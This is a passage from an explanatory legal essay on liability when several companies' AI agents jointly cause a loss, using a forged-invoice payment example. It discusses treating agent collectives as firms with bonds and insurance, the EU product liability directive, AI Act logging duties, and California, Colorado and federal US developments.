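A presumption against the coordinator's developer would at least give victims someone to sue immediately and encourage that developer to work only with traceable partners. In the payment case, the planner is the closest thing to a coordinator, and it did nothing wrong. Its developer would still have to pay unless it could rebut the presumption, which again requires records.

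### Treating a collective of agents as a firm

A victim wouldn't need to work out which agents caused a loss if the group itself could pay. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) points to corporate law, which holds a firm liable as a single legal entity, rather than its employees. It suggests creating similar legal and technical structures for groups of agents.

Their wider plan supplies some of what such an entity would need. Agents would trade in a controlled market, each with an unforgeable identity tied to its owner's verified legal identity. Before taking on risky tasks, an agent would have to post a bond. It would lose the bond to the victim or an insurance pool if an independent AI overseer found it had acted maliciously or negligently. Insurers would charge more for riskier agents and could refuse to cover those without proper controls.

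In the payment case, this would let the company quickly claim 100,000 from the collective, and the owners could argue about A and the monitor later. But a firm can pay because it has assets. If each of the five agents had posted a bond of 5,000, the company would recover at most 25,000 from the bonds. Without enough bonds or insurance, the collective would resemble the insolvent auditing firm, and its owners could use it to shield their own money.

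Agent collectives are also less like firms than Tomašev and colleagues suggest. A firm's liability doesn't always replace that of its employees. In *Spencer v. Johnson*, for example, the employee was found 19% responsible. A law for agent collectives could likewise keep the owners liable alongside the group, which would give them less reason to use the group to avoid liability.

Membership is also a problem, because a group of agents may form for one task and dissolve an hour later, whereas a firm is registered and has people who can accept a claim on its behalf. The proposal therefore works best in a market that admits only registered agents. It would do less for harms on the open internet, even if the collective were a group agent in the philosophical sense, because what matters to the victim is whether somebody has registered and funded it.

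### The law in December 2026

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the European Union's 1985 product liability rules. It applies to products, including software, placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Where two or more businesses are liable for the same damage, the injured person can hold them jointly and severally liable. A business can't reduce what it owes by showing that a third party also contributed to the damage, and no contract can exclude its liability to the injured person.

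Only natural persons can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. The company in the payment case therefore couldn't claim. Suppose instead that the five agents managed the heating in a private house and a burst pipe caused damage of 100,000. If defective products from three manufacturers had caused the damage and the largest manufacturer was insolvent, the owner could collect the full amount from either of the other two.

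Some provisions suit cases with several agents. A court judging whether a product is defective must consider the foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to use with it. If the product's purpose is to prevent damage, as the monitor's is, the court must also consider any failure to do so. A manufacturer answers for defective components that it integrated or allowed others to connect. Courts will have to decide whether these components include an agent that another agent selected at runtime, the difficulty Srinivasan describes.

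The directive also eases the claimant's burden of proof. If a defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence after a court orders it to, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, or its causal link to the damage, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. Defendants can rebut these presumptions. The duty to disclose covers only evidence the defendant already has, so it doesn't require anyone to create handoff logs.

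Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. By late summer, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished and twelve others had drafts. The European Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal on liability for AI.

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, and other articles require their providers and deployers to keep the logs for at least six months. In 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules, including these duties. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Agents that pay a company's invoices probably don't count as high-risk. A duty to log each system's events also doesn't guarantee a common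 record across several companies.

California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Srinivasan notes that the law doesn't specify how to divide liability among three companies whose agents acted together.

Colorado has a rule for dividing fault between developers and deployers, but it covers only discrimination. Lathrop GPM's *Colorado enacts new law regulating automated decision making technology* explains that the state's new law allocates fault by relative responsibility and creates no joint and several liability beyond what already exists. Holland & Knight (2026) add that developers don't answer for uses they never intended, and that a contract can't make someone else pay for a party's own discrimination. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act*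 (2026) reports that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, provided that the state's attorney general has completed the necessary rules.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House wants to rely on lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, but experts warn that existing law may not cover rogue agents. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators of both parties are pushing to make the makers and users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable. Congress had enacted no such law by early December, and no American court appears to have ruled on harm caused jointly by several companies' agents. An American company that lost 100,000 to the forged invoice would have to rely on its contracts and its state's ordinary tort law. If the auditing firm were insolvent, the company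 could recover either the full 100,000 or 40,000, depending on which state's law applied.
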